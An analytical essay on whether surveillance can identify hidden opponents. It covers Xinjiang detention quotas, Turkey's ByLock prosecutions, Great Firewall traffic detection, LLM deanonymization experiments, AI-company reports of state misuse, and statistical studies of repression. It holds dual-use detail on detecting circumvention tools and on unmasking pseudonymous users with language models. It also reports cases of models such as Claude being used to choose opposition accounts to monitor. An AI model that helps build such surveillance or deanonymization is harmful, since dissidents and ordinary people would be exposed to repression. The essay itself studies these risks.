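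This is the account of one anonymous official. If what he described was common, the system's records are wrong about many people. Officials would have labeled innocent people as extremists to fill quotas and cleared others without finding out where they had been, so an organizer would have passed as easily as a farmer. Better software could not easily correct this, because a program trained on these records would partly learn when officials had quotas to meet and when they were tired.

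### The users of ByLock

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government, and more than 250 people died. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, and calls their movement a terrorist organization. It found many suspects through ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that anyone could download from app stores between 2014 and early 2016.

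The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) sets out the government's evidence that only the Gülen movement used the messaging app ByLock. Users did not have to give a name or phone number, and they could contact someone only if they already knew that person's username. Messages deleted themselves. Turkey's intelligence agency, which had gained access to the app's server, classified about 15 million of the 17 million messages it recovered as concerning the movement's affairs. The police said that 5,922 of the 8,723 people facing charges over a secret network in law enforcement had used ByLock.

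Some of this evidence is weak. In a report the defence submitted, experts pointed out that WhatsApp and Signal also encrypt messages, and that Snapchat and Telegram can delete them. The police figure may also be circular, since investigators may have charged some of these people because they had used ByLock.

Even so, ByLock was probably a much stronger signal than anything on the Aksu List. The court's press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), reports that the authorities identified around 100,000 users, little more than 0.1% of Turkey's population of roughly 80 million. The police figure implies that 68% of the secret network used the app, which would make its members more than 500 times as likely to use it as other people. If the true share was only 10%, they would still be about 80 times as likely.

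But this is evidence of a connection to the movement, not of involvement in the coup. More than 8,000 soldiers took part in the attempt. Even if all of them had used ByLock, which is unlikely, they would make up only about 8% of the 100,000 users.

The group's ByLock messages also evidently did not give the state enough warning to prevent the July 2016 coup attempt. The intelligence agency got into the server's databases early that year, but it did not circulate its technical report until October, and prosecutors received the first list of users in December. It is unclear how much the agency had worked out by July.

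#### Thousands of people wrongly listed

To identify ByLock's users, the agency found nine IP addresses that the app's server had used. Internet providers' records showed which connections from Turkey had reached those addresses, and the authorities matched these connections to phone and broadband subscribers.

In November 2014 ByLock's administrator announced a block on a range of Turkish addresses, which the agency believed was meant to force users in Turkey to connect through a VPN. The records therefore exposed only people who had connected before they needed a VPN or whose VPN had briefly failed, so the most careful users were the least likely to appear on the list.

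By March 2017 the agency had a list of 129,862 users. In December the authorities removed 11,480 people, equal to about 9% of that number, after discovering that a trap application called Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain") had connected them to ByLock's server without their knowledge. The authorities made the mistake when they linked traces to people, before anyone had to judge what using ByLock meant. The case also shows that someone can make people who aren't hiding look as if they are, and so hide the real users among people who have never heard of the app.

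Government experts said accidental connections leave a recognizable pattern in the records. An expert for Yüksel Yalçınkaya, whose case reached the European Court, found that the records in his case did not rule out an accidental connection.

### What the European Court decided

A court in Kayseri, in central Turkey, had convicted Yalçınkaya of belonging to an armed terrorist organization. The main evidence was that he had used ByLock in October 2015. The court also cited his account at Bank Asya and his membership of a trade union and an association, but the government accepted that these would not have been enough to convict him without ByLock.

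Turkish courts treated the use of ByLock as conclusive evidence against a person, regardless of what they had written or to whom. The government argued that nobody without a link to the organization could have downloaded and used the app, and that its users were in a position to know the organization's illegal aims. It also cited the difficulty of reading secure messages and the organization's unusual secrecy.

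In September 2023 the Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the European Court's most important cases, ruled that the conviction violated the principle of no punishment without law. Under Turkish law, a member of a terrorist organization has to know about its violent aims and intend to further them, and using an app doesn't establish either. Turkey's own Court of Cassation had accepted that people in the first two of the movement's seven layers might not know of such aims, and some suspects had testified that ByLock spread to the lower layers over time.

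The judges agreed that using ByLock could suggest some connection with the movement, but objected that Turkish courts had inferred guilt from this connection almost automatically, which made it very hard for an accused person to clear himself. They also found the trial unfair, partly because Yalçınkaya never received the raw data and the Turkish courts did not explain why.

Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, called the judgment unacceptable. He argued that the court had overstepped its jurisdiction by examining evidence that Turkish courts at all levels had deemed sufficient (Euronews, 2023).

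After the ruling, the Kayseri court retried Yalçınkaya and upheld his conviction in March 2024, again citing ByLock and his union membership, according to The Arrested Lawyers Initiative (2025), a campaign group. In the Council of Europe's *H46-41 Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2025), the committee that supervises compliance with the European Court's judgments welcomed examples of Turkish rulings in other cases, particularly from the Court of Cassation, that did look for knowledge and intent. It also asked Turkey to consider measures so that the European Court would not have to find the same violation in numerous further cases.

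About 8,500 similar applications were waiting in 2023, and the court has since dealt with many of them in batches. Its notice *Judgment concerning Türkiye* reports the same findings for 239 applications. In 2025 the court found violations in another 2,440 cases, according to *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 ByLock cases* by MLSA, a Turkish legal organization. Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026) reports three more judgments covering 947 people, and a call by an independent member of parliament for a law allowing retrials for those convicted over ByLock.

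In May 2026 the Grand Chamber again found punishment without law, this time in the case of a man named Yasak, whom a Turkish court had convicted of the same offence (*Grand Chamber judgement concerning Türkiye*). The lawyer Ufuk Yeşil argues in *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (2026) that this judgement extends the 2023 ruling.

### Lead, proof and offence

Neither country had formally made it a crime to avoid surveillance in this way. Human Rights Watch notes that Chinese law does not make it a crime for individuals to use WhatsApp, Telegram or a VPN. The Turkish government insisted that it treated the use of ByLock only as evidence. In both countries, though, people lost their freedom for behaviour that was supposed to be only a reason to investigate them or one part of a case against them.

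In Xinjiang this happened because a system that raises 24,412 suspicions in a week leaves little time to investigate each one properly, and the people it flags have no lawyer or court to insist on a proper investigation. In Turkey the accused had trials, but the courts treated one fact as proof of everything else the prosecution had to establish. The European Court compared the result to strict liability, under which a person can be guilty without knowing or intending anything wrong.

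How strong an evasion signal needs to be depends on its use. In the earlier example of a nationwide search, one evader in 168 was an organizer. That may be enough for a lead, but a court that treated evasion as proof would convict 167 innocent people for every organizer.

If a government makes hiding from surveillance an offence, precision no longer seems to be a problem, because everyone who hides is guilty by definition. The government can then report thousands of correct convictions without finding a single opponent. The offence may still help it find opponents indirectly, as in the earlier example of a VPN ban.

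European courts have limited more than one of these uses. The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 ruling allowed computer searches only when there was a specific danger, even if the results served only as leads. The European Court's ruling on punishment without law was narrower, since it left Turkish courts free to consider ByLock alongside evidence of what a particular person knew and intended. But such limits work only if governments and lower courts follow them, and at Yalçınkaya's retrial a Turkish court convicted him again after the European Court had ruled in his favor.

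### When a ruler does not mind punishing the innocent

In Xinjiang, the authorities collected far more data and detained far more people at the same time. Steinert, by contrast, expects a regime that tolerates no opposition to imprison fewer people as its intelligence improves.

One possible explanation is that each new source of records, such as petrol purchases or electricity meters, also produces new gaps and mismatches, and so more doubtful cases for officials to check. If alerts arrive faster than officials can check them, a regime that detains people in doubtful cases will detain more of them as it collects more data. Another is that the government wanted to detain large numbers of people anyway and used the alerts as reasons. The quotas the official described point to this second explanation, but both could be true.

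Detention on this scale can break up opposition groups without the authorities ever finding them. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people, which would be about 8% of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims. If the authorities had picked them at random, a group of 5 would have had a 33% chance of losing at least one member, and a group of 30 a 91% chance. Some groups would probably have stopped meeting after such a loss. A decline in organized opposition after the detentions would therefore be poor evidence that the flags identified organizers.

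False alarms are a problem even for a ruler who does not care about the people they harm, because officials who are checking on a farmer with a broken phone are not looking for organizers. Officials have to visit everyone the system flags, and in June 2017 more than a fifth of the people on one week's list could not be detained. An official told Human Rights Watch that everyone wanted to leave and nobody was doing the work properly.

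Directly measuring how well the flags worked would require investigating a random sample of people the system had not flagged and comparing them with those it had. The comparison would still fail if investigators counted drunkards as extremists, because they would not have a reliable count of opponents in either group.

The Turkish evidence is somewhat better because the recovered messages independently indicate that many ByLock users were in contact with the movement. But the movement had been present throughout Turkish society for years, and investigators could also look for its members in bank records and union membership lists. The ByLock case therefore shows that a rare app can expose much of a large network the state already knows about, but it is much weaker evidence that a government could use such an app to discover an unknown network.

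## What machine learning adds: experiments and documented uses

Nobody outside the Chinese government can check how often the alerts in Xinjiang were right, but researchers have measured error rates in experiments on disguised internet traffic and on people who post under false names.

### Traffic that looks like nothing else

China's Great Firewall, the state system that blocks foreign websites, also blocks the tools people use to get round it. Some of these tools encrypt everything they send from the first byte, so that their traffic has no recognizable pattern. Ordinary encrypted web traffic begins with an exchange in a standard format that sets how the rest will be encrypted. Traffic that looks completely random is therefore unusual, and in November 2021 the firewall began to block it.

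Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out the firewall's rules by sending test messages between their own computers inside and outside China and recording which ones got through. The firewall applies at least five simple tests to the first packet of data. It exempts traffic that contains readable text, has an uneven mix of ones and zeros, or begins like a common protocol, and blocks the rest, seemingly without any definition of a forbidden connection. Herold's police removed ordinary electricity customers from a list in much the same way. Full encryption is a nearly pure evasion signal, because the attempt to reveal nothing exposes the connection, and simple rules are enough to detect it.

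Wu and colleagues estimated the false alarms by applying the same rules to 1.7 billion connections at an American university, where they expected hardly anyone to be evading censorship. The rules would have blocked 0.6% of the connections. If one connection in 1,000 came from a circumvention tool and the rules caught all of these, only about one in seven blocked connections would come from such a tool.

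The firewall reduces this problem by applying the rules only to certain address ranges, mostly those of companies that rent out servers, where somebody might run a proxy (a relay that passes traffic on to blocked sites). In a scan of 5.5 million internet addresses, 98% were unaffected. This restriction should make circumvention a larger share of the connections the firewall inspects. The firewall also blocks only about 26% of the connections that match its rules, apparently at random. This doesn't improve precision, because it spares the same share of circumvention as of ordinary traffic, but it still catches people who keep using the same proxy. Someone who makes ten matching connections has a 95% chance of being blocked at least once.

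The signal weakened once people knew about it. Developers began to change their tools in January 2022, and the changes reportedly still worked in February 2023. A later presentation by Wu dates the end of this kind of blocking to 15 March 2023. The authorities may have stopped because the method no longer worked. They may also have intended it only for a sensitive period, since it began two days before a major Communist Party meeting and ended two days after the meetings at which Xi Jinping was reelected president.

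### Finding the servers

In *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) tested how much machine learning improves on this. They used more than 60 million connections from a university's wifi network, including some they generated with tools that disguise connections to Tor. One existing method caught 98% of the connections disguised with a tool called obfs4 and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 97% of the connections it flagged were disguised. With one disguised connection for every 1,000 ordinary ones, that share fell to 3%.

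A neural network lowered the false alarm rate to 0.29%, but at that base rate only about 25% of its flags would be correct. The older method also made more mistakes on unusual connections. It wrongly flagged 13% of the ordinary connections that used the least common network ports, more than four times its overall false alarm rate.

Wails and colleagues then combined the results for all the connections to each server, instead of judging each connection separately, because circumvention tools tend to return to the same few servers. After at most 38 connections per server, they had found every circumvention server and had no false positives. Connections to an ordinary server will sometimes look suspicious by chance, but rarely again and again. The method needs only 14 bits of memory for each server it tracks.

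The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the results come from one campus and the researchers ran only eight obfs4 servers. They also tuned a detector by hand to recognize obfs4. The tuning greatly reduced false alarms, but the detector caught only 47% of the disguised connections, and none after the researchers made a small change to the disguise.

Disguising VPN traffic may also work less well than users believe. In *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) identified connections to 34 of 41 VPN configurations that were supposed to be obfuscated. Such techniques matter beyond China because a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, exports systems similar to the Great Firewall to several autocratic governments (Apostol, 2025, *Geedge Networks Linked to China's Great Firewall Export*).

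A state that has found a circumvention server can look up which of its citizens connect to it, but even a nearly perfect list of people who evade censorship may be a poor guide to who opposes the state. For *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people in China who regularly bypass the firewall. More than half used cheap commercial proxies known as "airports", for reasons that included speed, ease of use and access to ChatGPT and Netflix. Most of the 15 airports the researchers tested also imposed some of the state's censorship, with 12 blocking websites of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and nine blocking foreign news outlets.

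The survey reached people through online communities devoted to circumvention, so its respondents were probably more committed than most users. Many airports accept payment through Alipay and WeChat Pay, which the government monitors, so the authorities might learn the names of many customers from payment records without analysing any traffic.

### The names behind pseudonyms

A pseudonym is a much weaker sign of evasion than a disguised connection, because almost everyone on many forums uses a pseudonym. What people write under a pseudonym can still identify them. Someone might mention their town in one post, their old university in another and an unusual job in a third. A patient investigator could always put these details together, but doing so for everyone took too long.

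In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether language models can identify people from anonymized online profiles. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each profile to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. In nearly all the others it declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

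In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They compared their system with an older technique, developed to identify people from their film ratings, which looks for rare attributes that two profiles share. The table shows the percentage of people each method matched correctly when the researchers tuned it so that 90% or 99% of its guesses were right.

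| Method | Matched at 90% precision | Matched at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older technique | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for similar profiles, using a language model's summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same search, after which a model reads the likeliest matches | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, almost all of the improvement came from having a model read the candidates and decide whether two accounts belonged to the same person.

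The task became only gradually harder as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, the system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues estimate that it would still find about 27% among 100 million, although that assumes the trend continues far beyond the range they tested. People who write more are also easier to find. When the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two accounts, the system reconnected 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both accounts and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. The experiments used models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models would probably do better.

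#### When most people have no match

In the main tests, everyone the system searched for was in the database. The police often cannot assume this. The author of an anonymous post, for example, may not be in their records, and the system then has to detect that there is no match.

Lermen and colleagues therefore added 5,000 accounts that had no match. They calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find about 9% of the people who did, with 90% of its guesses correct. But 5,000 accounts are too few to show that the system can overcome the base-rate problem this well. For 90% of its guesses to be correct, it could wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts without a match. A single error among the 5,000 would have lowered the calculated share of correct guesses to about 4%, so the system evidently made none at that setting. However,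 making no errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, at which fewer than 2% of its guesses would be correct.

The people in these tests had also made little effort to hide. The Hacker News users had published their real identities, and the researchers acknowledge that such people may reveal more than someone who wants to stay anonymous. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The system seems to have correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research and named the wrong person twice. But scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish papers about the projects they describe.

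These experiments support the claim that surveillance finds opponents, but they provide little evidence on whether evasion gives people away, because the system identifies pseudonymous users from what they chose to write, not from their use of a pseudonym. This is a serious problem for people who criticize the government under a false name, since the government already knows which account interests it and needs only the owner's name. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm the identity of an existing suspect. Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that it can also supply a name when the suspect is only an account. They do not suggest that it can find opponents who write nothing about politics.

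### Looking unimportant

A state may know who belongs to a group but not who leads it. Analysts often try to infer who the leader is from centrality, a family of measures of how well connected each member is. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) studied whether a person could lower his centrality without losing influence. In the network behind the September 11 attacks, changing very few connections was enough to disguise Mohamed Atta's leading position.

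This is a reason not to rely on centrality alone. But Waniek and colleagues altered the connections on a map of a network, while a real leader would have to change whom he talks to and get others to do the same. A state with earlier records might notice the change, though how suspicious it looked would depend on how often ordinary people's contacts shift in similar ways. A state that could read the group's messages would need to count connections less, because the messages might show who was giving instructions.

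### When people stop saying what they think

All these methods depend on accurate records of people, and repression gives people a reason to make their records misleading. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a state represses its citizens, the less useful information its data contains and the worse its AI performs.

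He tested this on censorship. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), he scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand.

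A likely reason is that a model learns to recognize criticism from examples. If censors delete critical posts and most people are too frightened to write them, the training data contains few examples, and those come from unusually bold people. When more cautious people begin to complain, they may do so in ways that are missing from the training data.

Yang's experiment concerns posts, which are a different target from groups. A state can also get some of the missing examples from abroad. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which Yang co-wrote, points out that data from democracies are valuable for AI that autocracies use for repression. General-purpose language models learn from text written all over the world, much of it openly political, so they should need fewer local examples to recognize criticism. This has probably made the problem less severe since Yang's experiment, although the Carnegie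 Endowment (2026) still counts it among the inherent limits of China's AI censorship.

Foreign data are less helpful for learning what a particular person thinks. If a shopkeeper in Kashgar never complains to anyone, a model trained on millions of complaints about other governments still has little evidence of the shopkeeper's views. Amodei expects that a much more powerful AI could infer such unspoken views. The experiments on pseudonyms do not test this, because they use what people wrote. Foreign text also does not correct false official records, such as those that officials in Xinjiang reportedly made to meet quotas.

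### What governments have tried

*The party's AI* by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) is an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study of China's use of AI. According to the institute's summary in The Strategist, *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party is already using generative AI to deepen its repression. OpenAI has published more detail about individual attempts to do this, because it can see what people ask ChatGPT before it bans them.

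Several of these users wanted help with tools for watching social media. In *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), OpenAI describes users, probably from China, who wrote sales pitches for a system they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant, which they said could find online calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One user debugged code for the system, which relied mainly on Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta. If the system worked, a foreign model helped with the data problem that Yang describes. OpenAI could not verify the users' claims about the system or see whether anyone had used the code.

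OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of journeys by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. A user who was probably linked to a government body asked ChatGPT only for help with the proposal, and did not define "high-risk". Another user asked ChatGPT to identify the organizers of a petition in Mongolia, but it returned only public information, which did not include their names. Of all these cases, this request came closest to a direct search for hidden organizers.

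*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send warnings. The users wrote in terms typical of Chinese public security officials, but OpenAI could not establish whom they worked for. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest ways to collect it. Such a system would also start from a list of people the authorities already wanted to watch.

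OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the largest operation. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit progress reports on what he called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, the operations had 300 staff in his province alone and used AI for monitoring and profiling. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of his descriptions, including fake accounts that impersonated well-known dissidents. But most of the targets it names were already public critics, so the operators did not have to find them before trying to silence them. The user also described the arrest of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a message in support of Taiwan. OpenAI does not explain how the police identified her.

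These cases are good evidence that people working for the Chinese state, or hoping to sell to it, want AI that can find protests and track suspects. They are also evidence that language models can help such people write code and paperwork. None is a confirmed case of a model finding an organizer unknown to the authorities. Anthropic's reports come closer, since the Iranian unit used Claude to choose 39 opposition accounts to monitor, but that does not establish that the account owners were organizing anything.

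The absence of a confirmed success is weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI calls what it saw a limited snapshot, and it does not allow access to its models from China, so these users had to get around this restriction to use ChatGPT. The "special operations" relied mainly on models the operators ran on their own computers, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Developers cannot see how people use models run this way, so the most successful uses may never appear in a company's report.

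### When checking a suspect becomes cheap

The searches in Germany and Xinjiang produced more names than officials could properly investigate. Software that reads and links records with little human labor could change this, even if the first list of suspects were no more accurate.

In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, a 99% accurate scan of a million people, ten of whom are real threats, would wrongly flag about 10,000. If an officer spent four hours on each file, checking them all would take 20 officers about a year. Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 for each automated attempt to identify someone. Deciding whether a person is an organizer is a different task, but if it cost about the same, a machine could review all 10,000 files for about $40,000.

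If this review were also 99% accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first scan, it would leave about 100 innocent people on the list, along with nearly all of the ten real threats. A third review of the same quality would leave about one innocent person. In practice, the errors would often be related, especially if the same model reread the same records. A second look at Ahmad Zaidan's travel data would probably have flagged him again, whereas his published journalism would have explained his travels. The gain therefore comes from consulting a new kind of record. Each search could involve many more records than an officer would have time to read.

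Automated checking also weakens Anastasopoulos and Lian's objection that a low threshold for suspicion leads the police to harass innocent people. If software clears most of those people before an officer visits anyone, they may never learn that they were suspects. The state can then lower the threshold and miss fewer organizers. This assumes that officials want to clear innocent people, which isn't true of officials who have to meet a detention quota.

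Reviewing people's other records would improve evasion signals the most, because these signals are usually too weak to act on but good enough to produce a first list of people to review. In the earlier example of a country of 10 million, 99,990 ordinary people and 600 organizers evaded surveillance. Most of the ordinary evaders would be easy to clear, since their other records would show that they used a VPN to watch films or switched off their phones at work. If a review cleared 95% of them and none of the organizers, about 5,000 innocent people would remain on the list, and the share of organizers would rise from 0.6% to almost 11%, even though the review had found no evidence against anyone still listed.

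Many of the innocent people who remained would be those with few records, such as the old, the poor and the recently arrived. The review would also mistakenly clear some organizers whose records looked ordinary. The state would still have to investigate the remaining 5,600 people by older methods, but that would be 95,000 fewer than before the review.

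## Statistical studies of surveillance, protest and repression

Checking suspects with little effort helps a ruler only if it reduces protests or makes him harder to remove. Researchers have looked for these effects by comparing places and years with more and less surveillance. None of their studies measures the evasion signal, which would require knowing who had switched off a phone or used a VPN, and which of those people were organizers. The datasets below record purchases, arrests, killings and protests, but not who evaded surveillance.

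### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Chinese police buy facial recognition where there has been unrest, so a simple comparison would make the technology appear to cause protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by comparing how places with more and less of the technology reacted to the same kind of trigger. They combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts that concerned public security. In one of these, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

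They first confirmed that unrest leads police to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Purchases rose mainly after the unrest, which suggests the police were responding to it. An estimate based only on unrest that the weather helped to cause was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. But that method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24.

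The weather also allowed them to estimate whether the technology reduced later unrest:

1. They started with 18 weather measurements, such as rainfall, thunder and visibility, and used software to select the combinations that best predicted unrest in a prefecture. The prediction also took account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day.
2. They added up the daily predictions for each quarter. A high total meant that conditions had favoured unrest.
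3. They checked whether favourable conditions produced less additional unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial-recognition AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. For example, weather that would otherwise have led to 12 additional incidents in a prefecture would have led to nine. The table compares this result with those for other factors that might have reduced unrest. Its ranges are approximate and based on the standard errors that Beraja and colleagues report.

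| What the prefecture had more of | Reduction in the weather's effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI bought by the police | 25% | 0% to 49% |
| Police AI combined with surveillance cameras | 62% | 13% to over 100% |
| Facial-recognition AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies | 5% | −2% to 11% |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1% | −3% to 5% |

The effect of police AI is uncertain, because in two of the four versions of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. AI in hospitals and schools made little difference, which counts against the idea that modern, well-run local governments simply have less unrest. But the ranges for police AI and other AI overlap, so the data do not firmly establish that either worked better.

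The design is also limited because police chose how much AI to buy, unlike the weather, which no one controls. The weather may have affected unrest less in prefectures that bought a lot of AI for some reason the researchers did not measure. They tested several alternative explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders, and none explained the result. The weather strongly predicted unrest only in combination with unrest elsewhere, so the study may partly measure how readily existing unrest spreads to a prefecture.

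#### Less unrest, or a weaker reaction to the weather

A weaker reaction to favourable weather does not necessarily mean less unrest overall. In quarters with average weather, prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI had almost as much unrest as others, and those with more of both AI and cameras had about a quarter of a standard deviation more unrest. The police probably bought the equipment where they expected trouble, so this is poor evidence that it caused unrest. For the same reason, the study does not give a reliable figure for how much unrest the technology prevented in total.

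Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. Around 30% were demands, such as for material aid or a change of policy, and 45% were threats, such as to boycott. Software compiled the incidents from news reports, so the data omit protests that no journalist covered. If the police became better at keeping protests out of the news as they bought more AI, unrest would appear to fall even if it did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, that counts based on Radio Free Asia are very similar, and that the results hold for protests, demands and threats separately. This evidence makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

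A contract also shows only that the police bought a system, not that it worked or that they used it on protesters. Hiring patterns provide some indirect evidence of use. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it provides little evidence about the region where surveillance has been most intense.

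#### Detection or deterrence

The police might have used facial recognition to find organizers and detain them before a protest, or people might have stayed at home because they expected the police to identify them afterwards. The study has no data on arrests or on what people believed, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Surveillance cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest. People can see a camera but not the software connected to it, so if seeing cameras were enough to deter people, cameras without the software should have had some effect. The ability to identify people by their faces therefore seems to matter, although rumours about that ability might be enough to keep people at home.

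Beraja and colleagues also found that repression benefited the companies that supplied technology for it. Within two years of receiving its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including products for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. They use the term "AI-tocracy" for this cycle, in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve AI. However, they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI, at least not yet.

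### More arrests and less welfare

Xu's theory is that a dictator who can identify radicals will arrest them and spend less on winning over everyone else. He used arrest data to test it on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the government introduced at different times in different places.

The first phase connected population databases to internet monitoring tools and to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. It also included a list of people the police considered a threat to stability. Its targets included petitioners, who travel to a higher level of government to complain about local officials. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who could stop him on the way.

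About 40 prefectures had completed this phase by 2005, and the other 280 finished later. Xu used difference-in-differences, comparing how spending changed in the two groups' counties. This method assumes that spending in both groups would have followed parallel paths without the new system. By this estimate, counties with the system spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A different method, which allows for past spending, gives 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The central government paid for most of the surveillance system, so the increase was mainly for other things, such as officers to act on the information it collected.

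The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a database kept by a commission of the US Congress. The database drew on lists from human rights organizations and had 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. Counties with the cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than they otherwise would have. The average for all counties was 0.13, so the number almost doubled.

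The increase is very small in absolute terms. The cameras were associated with one additional political prisoner every ten years in a typical county of half a million residents, or about 60 a year across all 660 counties. In Xinjiang, officials sent more than 15,000 people to camps in one week of 2017. The database certainly misses many detentions, since it contains only those that human rights organizations heard about, but the contrast fits the idea that repression elsewhere in China is targeted. The increase remained statistically significant when Xu excluded Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing.

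Arrests could increase even if cameras found no unknown opponents, because the police might have arrested people they already knew about or started to treat milder behaviour as dangerous. Xu considers the second explanation unlikely because most of those detained for online activity had used the internet to mobilize others. But the data do not show how the police found each prisoner, and nobody knows how many opponents they missed.

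By 2017 the difference between the pilot counties and the others had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he cannot test either explanation with his data. His suggestion that people had learned to hide is the closest any of these studies comes to studying evasion. A simpler possible explanation is that many of the other counties also had the cameras by 2017, since the pilot counties were meant to demonstrate them to the rest of the country.

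Steinert found the opposite pattern in East Germany, where counties with more informers had fewer political prisoners. His theory is consistent with both results because it predicts that better information reduces imprisonment only where a regime tolerates no opposition. The Chinese government might be that intolerant in Xinjiang and more concerned with costs elsewhere, but the number of detainees in Xinjiang rose along with the amount of data.

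#### What happened to public spending

As Xu predicted, counties that had completed the first phase increased their welfare spending by less than other counties did, by about 31 million yuan per county. Their agricultural spending also grew by 10 million yuan less, while their security spending grew by 29 million yuan more. Education spending showed no clear difference. Because the shortfall in other spending was larger than the increase for security, he argues that counties were not just moving money into security from other budgets.

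Grain output grew by almost 5% less in the pilot counties with cameras than elsewhere, and the number of hospital beds by 2.4% less, but there was no clear effect on welfare centres or schools. Xu interprets the slower growth in grain output as a sign of reduced government support. It could also mean that the pilot counties were urbanizing faster than the others, which might affect arrests as well. However, the number of political prisoners had followed almost the same trend in both groups before the last and largest wave of cameras.

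If the theory is right, detection also harms moderate citizens whom the police never suspect, because they lose welfare they would otherwise have received.

### Internet access and killings in Syria

Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that a ruler under threat faces a difficult choice over internet access. Leaving the internet on lets the state collect intelligence for targeted repression, while cutting it off makes it harder for the opposition to organize but deprives the state of that intelligence.

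She tested this on the Syrian civil war, using software to sort descriptions of killings into targeted and untargeted ones. Targeted killings, in which the killers chose a particular victim, made up a larger share of the total where people had better internet access than where access was restricted. Her argument applies especially to areas that the regime did not fully control, presumably because it had fewer informers and officials there.

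In an earlier version of the analysis, Gohdes (2014) estimated that about one in four killings was targeted in provinces where the internet was fully available. So even where access to digital information was best, most killings did not depend on identifying anyone.

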